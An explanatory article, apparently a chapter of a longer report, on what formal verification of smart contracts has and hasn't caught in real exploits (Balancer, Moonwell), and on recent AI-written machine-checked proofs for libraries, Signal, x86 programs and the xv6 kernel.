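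The coming Glamsterdam upgrade will also limit the theorems, both because it introduces new gas costs and because the theorems cover only histories that end before it.

### Other proofs about bytecode

KEVM, an older model of the EVM, has supported similar proofs for years. In 2020, auditors at dapp.org used it to prove what each function of the Uniswap V2 pair does in a single call. Their proofs covered the same bytes that Baek studied and included exact gas costs. For this contract, Baek adds a proof that covers any sequence of calls. KEVM proofs also exist for earlier versions of the deposit contract.

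Halmos requires much less work from its users. Before the withdrawal-request contract came into use, a16z ran Halmos to compare the contract's bytecode with code written from the official specification. The check followed each loop only up to a limit, which Baek's proofs do not have. A quick check with Halmos is still the more practical first step for a team that wants to find mistakes before a launch.

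The closest comparison is EquiVM, which Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built in Lean. Its users write a specification of the whole contract in Stele, a language similar to Solidity, and an AI agent proves that the bytecode matches it. Users can then prove a rule about the specification, such as "the supply equals the sum of the balances", and transfer it to the bytecode. Agents proved that the bytecode matched the specification for 35 real contracts. The nine measured in detail took GPT-6 Astra six to 35 hours each, and four needed only the initial prompt.

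Five of those nine match code on the main network, apart from values set at deployment and, in one case, a hash that the compiler adds. The deployed versions of two others came from Solidity compilers with a known bug that can leave old data in storage when a contract replaces a list. After the agents ran into the bug while preparing the specifications, the researchers switched to compilers without it and proved the new bytecode correct, but those proofs don't cover the deployed versions.

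EquiVM also leaves out gas and accepts any run that uses it up. A contract that looped on every call until its gas ran out would therefore match any specification. For some calculations, EquiVM relies on Lean's compiler as well as Lean's small proof checker, so its trusted base is larger than Baek's.

EquiVM is better suited to contracts that are still changing. After small changes to the source code of Safe, a widely used wallet, an agent repaired the proof in less than two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original. Adapting the proof to Solidity's other compilation method took 11 hours. Baek's approach makes more sense for a contract like WETH9, whose code will never change and whose users mainly need to know that they can get their ether back.

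## What was left unproved in contracts that lost money

On November 3, 2025, an attacker drained more than $100 million from pools on the exchange Balancer. Certora had formally verified properties of Balancer's stable pools in 2022, and the attack violated none of them.

### What Certora had proved

A stable pool holds tokens whose exchange rate changes little, such as ether and a token that represents staked ether. Depositors receive pool shares called BPT. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), the company had proved that users' BPT balances never add up to more than the recorded supply, and that nobody can create BPT without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

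These properties rule out mistakes like the one that gave Alice 30 extra tokens, but they don't determine how much a trader has to pay in a swap, which is where the pools lost money.

### The rounding step

When a trader asks for a certain amount of a token, the pool multiplies the amount by a scaling factor that includes the token's exchange rate, then works out the payment. Solidity calculates with whole numbers, so the pool has to round the product. Its function `_upscale` always rounded down, so traders paid for slightly less than they received. With a factor of 1.1, the error looks like this:

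| Units requested | Exact product | Rounded down | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.9 | 9 | 9.1% |
| 99 | 108.9 | 108 | 0.8% |
| 999 | 1,098.9 | 1,098 | 0.08% |
| 999,999 | 1,099,998.9 | 1,099,998 | 0.00008% |

The error is always less than one unit. One ether is 10^18 units, so nobody would notice the error in an ordinary trade. The developers knew about it and wrote in a comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal".

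Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security company OpenZeppelin, found that an earlier version of the comment went further, saying there would be no rounding error unless a pool replaced the standard scaling factors. Those factors were whole numbers, such as 10^12, that only adjusted for the number of decimals. Between July and September 2021, the developers introduced factors that include exchange rates in three types of pool, one of which was the composable stable pool, the main target of the attack.

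### How the attacker enlarged the error

In a composable pool, traders can swap BPT like any other token. Balancer also lets users combine many swaps in a batch and settle only the net result at the end. So the attacker could spend BPT they didn't have, as long as they returned it before the batch ended.

The attackers first swapped borrowed BPT for almost all the pool's tokens, which left tiny balances. Then they repeated a cycle of three swaps: one to set a balance where the rounding error was largest, one to exploit the error, and one to restore the balances. In the transaction that Brener and colleagues analysed, the attackers often requested 17 units in the middle swap when the pool held 18. The scaling factor was about 1.058, so the exact product was 17.99, but the pool rounded it down to 17, an error of 5.5%.

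Each underpayment reduced the pool's calculated value, D. The price of BPT, the pool's token, is D divided by the token's supply, so it fell too. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports more than 65 small swaps in a single transaction.

A simplified example shows why such small swaps were so profitable. Suppose an attacker borrows a million BPT worth $1 each and swaps them for tokens worth $1 million. If each cycle then lowers the price of BPT by 5%, the price after 30 cycles is about $0.21 (0.95^30). The attacker buys back the million BPT for about $210,000 and keeps about $790,000.

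Certora's two properties would still be true in this example. The balances never exceed the supply, and every purchase of BPT brings tokens into the pool, though too few.

Barda and colleagues put the total loss at $128.64 million. Rekt's *Balancer*, on a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, could trace only about $111 million and suggested that the rest included thefts by copycats. The first copycat struck 53 minutes after the original attack, and 27 other projects had copied Balancer's faulty code. Balancer paused its newer pools, but its time limit for pausing some older ones had expired. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports that about $45 million was recovered.

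### Which rule would have caught it

Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the bug. One is that swapping a token for another and back never leaves a trader with more than they started with. The other is that no operation reduces the value of a share. If D and S are the pool's value and share supply before an operation, and D′ and S′ are the values afterwards, this means:

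D′ × S ≥ D × S′

Proving this for the real code would have been hard. The pools used a formula from the exchange Curve, which for two tokens with scaled balances x and y is

4A(x + y) + D = 4AD + D³ / (4xy),

where A is a setting of the pool. The contract finds D by repeated approximation, so a solver has to deal with a loop, a cube and a division by a product of unknowns, with rounding along the way. In 2022 Certora replaced these calculations with simpler descriptions. It now says that this can hide small rounding errors that add up.

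Finding the violation would have been much easier than proving that a corrected pool has none. We can state a rule for `_upscale` alone, with a as the amount leaving the pool, f as the scaling factor times 10^18, and r as the result:

{a ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0} r := _upscale(a, f) {r × 10^18 ≥ a × f}

For a = 9 and a factor of 1.1, the rule requires 9 × 10^18 to be at least 9.9 × 10^18, which is false. A solver should find such a counterexample quickly, but the developers would have learned from it only that the rounding sometimes went the wrong way, which they had already noted in a comment. They also needed to know that someone could turn an error of less than one unit into a large loss. The rule about share value comes closer to showing that.

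Auditors had the same difficulty. Trail of Bits reported this vulnerability in October 2021 while reviewing another type of Balancer pool, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding in that pool type, so it gave the finding "undetermined severity". In September 2022 it reviewed the composable pools, but the stable pools' math library was outside the agreed scope.

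The three companies drew different lessons. Certora concluded that proving solvency is not enough and that verifiers also need rules about rounding and sequences of swaps. Trail of Bits argues that even the usual principle, "rounding must favor the protocol", misses problems that arise over several operations. It advises teams to write down and justify every rounding rule, then test those rules with a fuzzer and use formal verification for further assurance. OpenZeppelin blames audits that each cover only part of a changing project, and recommends continuous reviews. It sells such reviews, but its own audits support the point. During the second, from August 23 to September 10, 2021, the developers added one of the new types of pool, which the audit did not cover.

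The next version, Balancer v3, does not have the bug. Its developers simplified the pools, replaced the composable ones and set an explicit rounding direction for every calculation. Certora proved the rule about swapping back and forth, but only for a simplified model of the pools, because the real calculations were too complex for its Prover. It tested the cases the Prover couldn't handle. The evidence for v3 is much better than for v2, but it does not prove that the deployed code never rounds in a trader's favour.

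Other exchanges have had similar bugs. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on a Yearn pool later in November 2025. The attacker unbalanced the pool so much that repeated rounding down turned a product in its formula into 0, and the pool then issued far too many shares.

### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

On February 15, 2026, the lending platform Moonwell changed how it obtained the price of cbETH, a token that represents staked ether. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and one ether about $1,960. The price should therefore have been:

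1.12 ether per cbETH × 1,960 dollars per ether ≈ 2,200 dollars per cbETH

The new configuration left out the multiplication and reported a price of $1.12.

Moonwell's borrowers deposit tokens as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral in return. With cbETH mispriced at $1.12, automated traders could repay about a dollar and receive a token worth $2,200. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Rekt's *Moonwell* puts the loans left unpaid at $1,779,044.83, of which $1.03 million was in cbETH.

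Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit to almost nothing within four minutes. But correcting the price took five days because it required a vote and a waiting period, and traders could keep seizing collateral in the meantime.

The change carried the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6", and many commentators blamed the AI on weak evidence. Rekt attributes only small repairs to Claude, such as a check for negative prices, and the co-author line doesn't show who left out the multiplication. Claude missed the mistake, but so did GitHub's AI reviewer, the human reviewers and the voters, 99.1% of whom approved the change. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers could have made the same mistake, though he still criticised Moonwell's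 testing.

One of Moonwell's tests checked that the price was above zero, and $1.12 passes that test. No test checked whether the price was plausible, as Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy pointed out in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Deliberately changing the formula, as one does to test a specification, would have shown how weak the above-zero test was.

A proof could have caught the mistake if someone had stated the rule "the dollar price of cbETH equals its price in ether times the dollar price of ether" and the proof had covered the configuration as well as the code. Code that correctly passes on the number from its source will still pass on the wrong number if it is configured with the wrong source. Attaching units to prices would also have worked, since a checker could then reject "ether per cbETH" where the contract needs "dollars per cbETH".

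A cruder rule would require each new price to be within 50% of the last one. That would have blocked the change even if nobody knew the right formula. But it would also reject a correct price after a real crash, and borrowers could then keep borrowing against collateral that had lost most of its value.

### What no proof can establish about a price

Moonwell had already lost money because of a wrong price on November 4, 2025, the day after the Balancer attack. One of its price oracles reported that a single wrsETH, another token that represents staked ether, was worth about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* says an attacker began borrowing against wrsETH within 30 seconds. This time the price Moonwell received was wrong, so the platform could have applied the right formula and still lost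 the money.

No proof about a contract can establish that a reported price is right, because the true price depends on what people elsewhere would pay. A proof can only assume the price is accurate, as in "if the reported price is within 5% of the market price, the collateral covers every loan". Someone then has to judge whether that assumption is true, and it can hold for years before it fails.

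Developers can also prove rules that hold for any price. For example, a contract could let users borrow at most $100,000 per hour against wrsETH. A proof of that limit would hold even if wrsETH were priced at $5.8 billion, but the limit would also apply to honest users.

When the price comes from another contract on the same blockchain, however, the proof can include that contract's code. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains an attack on such a price with code adapted from Deus Finance, a lending platform that lost $3.1 million. The platform calculated the price of ether by dividing an exchange's balance of dollar tokens by its balance of ether tokens. The exchange allowed trades that kept the product of these two balances the same.

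| Step | Ether in the exchange | Dollars in the exchange | Price of ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 400,000 | $4,000 |
| Alice sells 100 ether for $200,000 | 200 | 200,000 | $1,000 |
| Alice repays Bob's loan of $100,000 and takes his 100 ether | 200 | 200,000 | $1,000 |
| Alice buys back her 100 ether for $200,000 | 100 | 400,000 | $4,000 |

Bob's collateral was really worth $400,000, so Alice gains $300,000. She does everything in one transaction, so nobody else can trade and correct the price before she finishes. If we model both contracts together, a tool can search for such a sequence and find that the rule "a trade can't make a healthy loan open to seizure" is false. A common defence is to use the average price over a period, which a single transaction can hardly change.

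### How many attacks tools could have stopped

Zhang and colleagues collected 516 bugs from 2021 and 2022, 462 from public audit contests and 54 from reports of attacks and bug bounties. They kept the 385 that an ordinary user could exploit, then listed the kinds of bug that 37 published tools and methods could detect. Even if every tool worked perfectly, 79.5% of the bugs would go undetected.

The 79.5% figure applies to tools with built-in checks for common mistakes. A specification written for the contract might find some of the bugs those tools miss, but it doesn't guarantee that the contract is safe. In one of the paper's examples, an interest calculation at the lending platform Compound passed nine audits and formal verification before someone exploited it to take more than $80 million.

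The contests and the attacks also involved different mistakes. Price manipulation accounted for 6% of the out-of-reach bugs in the contests but 34% of those in the attacks. Errors in accounting formulas accounted for 27% in the contests and 9% in the attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that auditors catch many accounting errors before deployment. The attacks involved only 35 out-of-reach bugs, so a few more or fewer would change these shares considerably.

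*Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024) tested five automatic tools on the contracts involved in 127 attacks that had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks, all involving reentrancy, which accounted for $149 million of the losses.

The researchers add that fuzzers with user-written rules, model checkers and formal verification could have prevented 47 attacks, worth $1.1 billion. This number is much less certain because they didn't run such tools on the attacks. They simply counted the 42 that exploited missing logic or checks and the five that exploited logic errors. Someone would still have had to think of each rule. But the count leaves out all 29 attacks that manipulated prices on the blockchain, and a suitable rule might have exposed some of those.

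Detection has improved since, but it still misses many attacks. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 276 attacks between October 2020 and March 2026 in which someone manipulated prices, balances or similar values, causing $524 million in losses. The best of seven detection methods found 50.4% of the attacks it was tested on.

Such totals also depend heavily on definitions. The list of the ten largest attacks of 2025 and 2026 includes two of Moonwell's losses but omits Balancer's loss, which was about three times as large as the biggest one listed. BlockSec, by contrast, describes the Balancer attack as price manipulation made possible by rounding.

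### Keys, people and operations

Most of the money stolen recently did not depend on a mistake in a contract. Hacken, a blockchain security company, gives these figures for 2025, and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* covers the second quarter of 2026:

| Cause | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and operations, such as stolen keys | $2,124 million (53%) | $675 million (88%) |
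| Phishing | $952 million (24%) | Not listed separately |
| Contract flaws | $512 million (13%) | $88 million (11%) |
| Developers who ran off with the money | $317 million (8%) | Not listed separately |
| Other | $100 million (2%) | Not listed separately |
| Total | $4,004 million | $764 million |

Contract flaws, however, caused most of the incidents in that quarter of 2026 (44 of 67). Unchained reports a similar pattern in figures from the security company Blockaid. In the first half of 2026, attacks on keys, signing systems and other operations accounted for 74% of the stolen funds but a minority of the incidents.

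A few large thefts dominate the totals. In February 2025, attackers took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. According to Vora and colleagues, the attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose wallet Bybit used, and changed the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff thought they were signing a routine transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet. The contract worked correctly, since the signatures were valid. Without this theft, contract flaws would account for about 20% of the 2025 losses instead of 13%.

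Two thefts, $285 million from Drift and $292 million from KelpDAO, made up three quarters of the losses in the second quarter of 2026. Without them, contract flaws would account for 47% of the losses instead of 11%. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, more than Hacken's total for all of 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026).

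Contract failures and human failures are not strictly separate, because a contract can limit what a key holder may do. In October 2025 the company Paxos accidentally created $300 trillion of a dollar token, then destroyed it within minutes. An authorised account had issued the instruction, but the contract had no upper limit on new tokens, so it would have failed the rule Bounded Supply. KelpDAO relied on a bridge between blockchains on which a single validator could approve transfers, so the bridge would have failed the rule "no single party can release more than $1 million". Hacken says an ordinary code audit would not have caught this problem, which is probably right if the auditors only compare the code with what its developers intended.

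Delays also limit the damage from stolen keys, because they give others time to notice and intervene. But they hold up repairs, as they did for Moonwell's users.

### Attacks that never happened

Counts of losses cannot show how well formal verification works, because an attack that a proof prevented leaves no record. In the data of Chaliasos and colleagues, for example, no attack exploited an integer overflow, although four of their five tools look for it. The researchers conclude that tools concentrate on mistakes attackers rarely exploit, but attackers may rarely exploit overflows because tools and newer versions of Solidity catch them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their data.

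The counts also lack a comparison group. Suppose that in one year attackers drain 18 of 900 unverified contracts and two of 100 verified ones. Ninety per cent of the drained contracts were unverified, but attackers drained 2% of each group. Equal rates wouldn't show that verification is useless, because teams are more likely to pay for it when a contract holds a lot of money, and attackers have more reason to study such contracts.

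Bugs found before deployment provide some of the missing evidence. OpenZeppelin says its audits have found more than 700 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities before they reached users. But nobody knows how many of these attackers would have found, or how much money they would have stolen. The Balancer bug, for example, went unexploited for four years, and for most of that time it would have looked like a harmless rounding error.

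## Extending proofs to ordinary software

Contracts are unusually easy to verify because they are small programs that run on a simple machine, and their code usually doesn't change after deployment. Browsers, operating systems and messaging apps have none of these advantages, and for decades very few such programs had a proof.

### Half a day per line

The best-known exception was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that manages memory and passes messages between programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof in Isabelle that its C code does what an abstract specification requires. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Each line of code needed 23 lines of proof and about half a working day. At the same rate, verifying Chrome's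 50 million lines would take about 115,000 person-years. Nearly half of the work on seL4 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, but the rest still took experts more than ten person-years.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has about 100,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of compiler, according to the website andygauge. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, estimated in 2009 that an early version with 42,000 lines of Coq had taken about three person-years.

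Some later systems needed less proof per line of code, such as 7 lines for SeKVM, which runs virtual machines, and 5 for Ironclad, a set of secure applications. But microkerneldude (2025), in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification*, warns against reading such lists as progress, because they mix handwritten proofs with proofs largely automated by SMT solvers. The projects also proved different things. A ratio from a small program also doesn't carry over to a large one. In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues studied proofs from seL4 and other projects and found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so a statement ten times as large would need a proof about a hundred times as long.

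### Languages without a definition

A proof also needs a formal semantics, which is an exact account of what each construct in the programming language does. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that older languages such as COBOL may have neither a formal semantics nor tools for writing proofs. It adds that users may not adopt a verified program even after someone has paid for it.

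Python has a reference manual, but in practice the language is defined by CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. The manual has little on odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean, line by line. One function counts the numbers in a range with the formula 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. C's unsigned arithmetic wraps around at 2^64 but Lean's integers have no limit, so the translation needs its own definitions of addition and subtraction.

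The agents test each Lean copy of CPython's C code against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent has to accept the result. By November 9, 2026, they had written 613,318 lines of Lean and covered 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. However, the theorems are about the Lean copies, and the only evidence that those copies match the C code comes from tests.

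Verifying the compiled program avoids most of this. The compiler has already turned every language feature and library function into processor instructions, so a single model of the processor covers programs in any language. Verification at this level also catches mistakes below the source code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes one such mistake, a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, on which a verified version of the compression library zlib was running. However, the proofs are much longer, as with EVM bytecode. The four largest results of autumn 2026 were all proofs about compiled programs.

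### When someone edits the code

A proof about WETH9 can remain valid as long as Ethereum's rules stay the same. But a typical Linux kernel release includes more than 10,000 changes, any of which could break a proof.

How much proof repair an edit requires depends on the invariants. Hoare's division loop, for example, has the invariant x = r + y × q. If a programmer makes the loop faster by subtracting 2y and adding 2 to q whenever r is at least 2y, the old invariant still holds, because (r − 2y) + y × (q + 2) = r + y × q, so the repair is routine. If the programmer instead drops q, adds up the subtracted amounts in a variable p, and divides p by y at the end, the program is still correct, but someone has to find a new invariant, "x = r + p, and p is a multiple of y". If the programmer stops the loop after 100 rounds to save time, the proof can't be repaired, because the remainder may now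 be larger than y. All three edits can break the old proof, and a failed check doesn't always show which kind of edit caused it.

Klein and colleagues also found that changes to seL4 varied widely in how much proof work they required. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change gave programs single-use permissions to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that many other proofs relied on, and repairing the proofs took about a person-year.

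Splitting a proof into layers reduces how much of it must be redone when the code changes. Developers of the Monad blockchain proved in Rocq that a rule about minimum balances ensures that accounts can pay their fees. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that they began before anyone had written the code and found a bug in the design within weeks. They later proved that the C++ function enforcing the rule is equivalent to the model used in the first proof. If someone now speeds up that function, only the proof of equivalence needs repair.

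The old version of a program can also serve as the specification for the new one. *lf-lean*, from the verification company Theorem, argues that much of the work on a large codebase rewrites existing features without changing what they do, so the new code's specification follows from the old code's. This saves people from writing specifications, but the new code has to reproduce the old code's mistakes, and a new feature still needs its own specification.

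AI systems can now do much of the routine work of repairing proofs. A June 2026 presentation from the organisation behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026) describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the part of the Move language that checks references to data, in a proof of 39,000 lines. Claude repaired proofs after changes, applied existing patterns to similar cases and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, makes a stronger claim in the same presentation: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

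That presentation promotes Lean and gives no repair times. But in the EquiVM project, an agent repaired the Safe wallet's proof after small changes in a fraction of the time the original proof took. This is good evidence that AI can repair a proof after one modest edit, but weaker evidence that it can maintain the proof of a program that hundreds of people edit for years, because a series of edits may eventually undermine the proof's design, as the reply permissions did in seL4.

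### Fuzz tests as theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries that were not written with verification in mind. Each library needed a specification, which they drew from its existing tests.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. To take part, developers write a short program that passes an input to their library. For a library that reads and writes a data format, it might look like this:

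```
test(input):
    tree := parse(input)
    if parsing succeeded:
        text := print(tree)
    release the memory
```

Where a fuzzer tries this program on many inputs, Anthropic and Theorem turned it into a claim about all of them:

{input is under 64 MB} test(input) {the program exits normally}

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "exits normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's small kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, each with its own test program.

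The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design with a simpler instruction set than the x86 chips in most PCs. In the model, each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and its file contains all its library code.

These proofs are extremely long. The proof for cJSON, a small library for the JSON data format, has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or 1,600 lines per line of C, which is 70 times seL4's ratio. One reason is that the compiled file also contains parts of the standard C library, such as the code that allocates memory, which the proof must also cover. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a file of 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines, so their length adds computing time rather than years of human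 work.

OpenNET puts the whole project at about 180 million lines of Rocq, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, since it means about 750,000 lines per entry point, whereas a billion would mean more than four million. The larger figure may include other work, but a higher line count would not make the theorems stronger.

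Trying to prove the libraries correct also revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The researchers also planted seven bugs as a test, and random testing missed five.

Claude wrote fixes for the bugs, and some of the proofs hold only for the library with those fixes. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

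The property is narrow. A JSON library that returned an empty result for every input would never crash, so it would satisfy the theorem unless the developers' test contained a stricter assertion. The theorem also covers only the functions that the test program calls.

OpenNET describes two further cases in which Anthropic went beyond proving that code doesn't crash. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the public standard for that compression format, which is a much stronger result because it concerns what the code computes. In the second, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of the language. Because Python has no official formal description, the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them,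 and the remaining differences, about 850, were all known edge cases.

### Signal's compiled code

Signal is a messaging app whose protocol encrypts messages so that only the sender and receiver can read them. Researchers had studied the protocol's design for years, but coding errors can make a program less secure even when its design is sound. For instance, the program might check a signature and then ignore the result.

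On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that agents in a system called AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. Human experts decided what to prove, and agents based on the Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs in Lean. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that this took four weeks and that Signal employees commented on the method. DeepMind has put the proofs on GitHub, according to *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (Newzroom dot Africa, 2026).

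Sources again disagree about the length of the proof. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts it at over three million lines, Schock at over six million, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) at about 6.5 million. The amount that people had to read matters more, and Schock puts that at about 1% of the code. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people had to read roughly 30,000 to 65,000 lines, several times the length of seL4's source code.

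Google DeepMind's AI agents verified selected security guarantees of a harness, a small program built around Signal's library, libsignal, that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages between them. This result is narrower than the headline of Ferreira (2026) suggests, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the library or the app around it, so a mistake in the app's screens or notifications could still expose a message. Like a proof about a program that uses a hash, a proof about encryption also has to assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

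DeepMind tested the system by reintroducing two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed into a separate copy of the code. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the code was unsafe. This is more informative than a failed attempt to prove the code safe, which might only mean that the agents stopped too early. It also shows that the specification rules out at least these two bugs. But both bugs were already known, and two examples can't show how many other mistakes the specification would allow.

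### A more complicated processor

Anthropic's proofs cover libraries running on RISC-V processors, but most people run those libraries on x86 or ARM and with a different C library. In mid-September 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began trying to prove properties of x86 programs. On October 30 they published a proof that covers a complete run of an x86 program containing glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first such proof (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

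The library is a large part of the difficulty. Before reaching the programmer's own code, a C program linked with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many different instructions as one linked on RISC-V with musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used. During this start-up, glibc compares two pieces of text with `strcmp`, a function that has 14 instructions and four jumps in musl. The version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it to compare many characters at once.

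Zellic's theorem states that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. The theorem allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up, as long as it doesn't do anything forbidden first, such as writing the wrong output. It assumes the exact processor model of Zellic's test machine, a single thread, no interference from other programs and a Linux kernel that always grants memory requests. The release, which Leip calls a research preview, shows that the method can work on the most common kind of PC processor. It does not yet show that the method can work on a hundred libraries.

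### An operating system on eight cores

All these proofs about Linux programs assume that the kernel works. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified a whole kernel, xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions, and its programmers had not designed it for verification. The verification took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, with Claude Code writing most of the proofs.

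Of the theorems proved about the kernel, the easiest to understand concerns what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as a message that the command failed to start. This guarantee depends on almost everything the kernel does, because a mistake in loading the program, giving it memory, switching between processes or handling interrupts could make something else appear on the screen. The theorem also covers stored files. If a user saves the word "again" in a file and the power fails after the system has reported success, the word must still be there after the restart.

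The proof holds for eight processor cores running at once, with power cuts at any moment. If one core replaces a 3 with a 5 in shared memory, another may still read 3 a moment later, because processors delay and reorder some reads and writes to save time. The proof has to allow for every such delay, even between the steps of a single instruction. To keep this manageable, it uses a logic in which each part of the proof owns certain registers and memory cells and can ignore the rest, much as a thread can rely on data that it has locked.

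Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. They also found and fixed a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which is part of their trusted base. The model comes from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard, so even a carefully chosen trusted base can contain errors that the proof can't rule out.

Their theorem states a safety property, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers ruled this out only by running the system and watching it respond. They didn't prove that every process keeps making progress, or that secrets can't leak from one process to another. And if the user overwrites the shell (the program that reads commands), the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the output, although the kernel still protects its own data.

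### Weeks instead of years

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would change the economics of verification, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. Less than a year later, the figures for time support this.

| Program | Code | Lines of proof | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years | The code matches an abstract specification |
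| CompCert | About 10,000 lines | 100,000 | Three person-years for an early version | Compiled programs behave like their source code |
| cJSON | 391 lines of C | 630,000 | Part of a few weeks' work on 123 libraries | The tested functions never crash |
| Signal | A compiled program for messages between two people | 3 to 6.5 million | Four weeks | Selected security guarantees hold |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days | The kernel keeps its invariants, and listed commands print the right output |

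The two kernels make the fairest comparison. Even if both MIT researchers worked on xv6 every day, they put in less than seven person-months, against 20 person-years for seL4. The theorems differ, so the comparison is rough. The seL4 team had to invent many of its tools, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on an existing logic and an existing model of the processor. But verifying xv6 was harder in some ways, because the original seL4 proof covered only one core and assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and some assembly were correct.

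Proving existing code correct therefore no longer takes experts years, but these projects still needed experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and many of the intermediate specifications themselves, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper. Leip also credits expert guidance. Anthropic's approach depends less on experts for each new library, but only because the developers had already written a fuzz test that could serve as the specification.

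Some of the remaining gaps are in the models. Most large applications use several threads, which the proofs for Linux programs leave out. The xv6 proof shows that proofs can cover threads, at least for a few thousand lines of code. Most applications also load shared libraries when they start, instead of including a copy in the program file. An operating system update can replace such a library, and the program that runs is then no longer the one that was proved correct. Real processors also have faults that no model describes.

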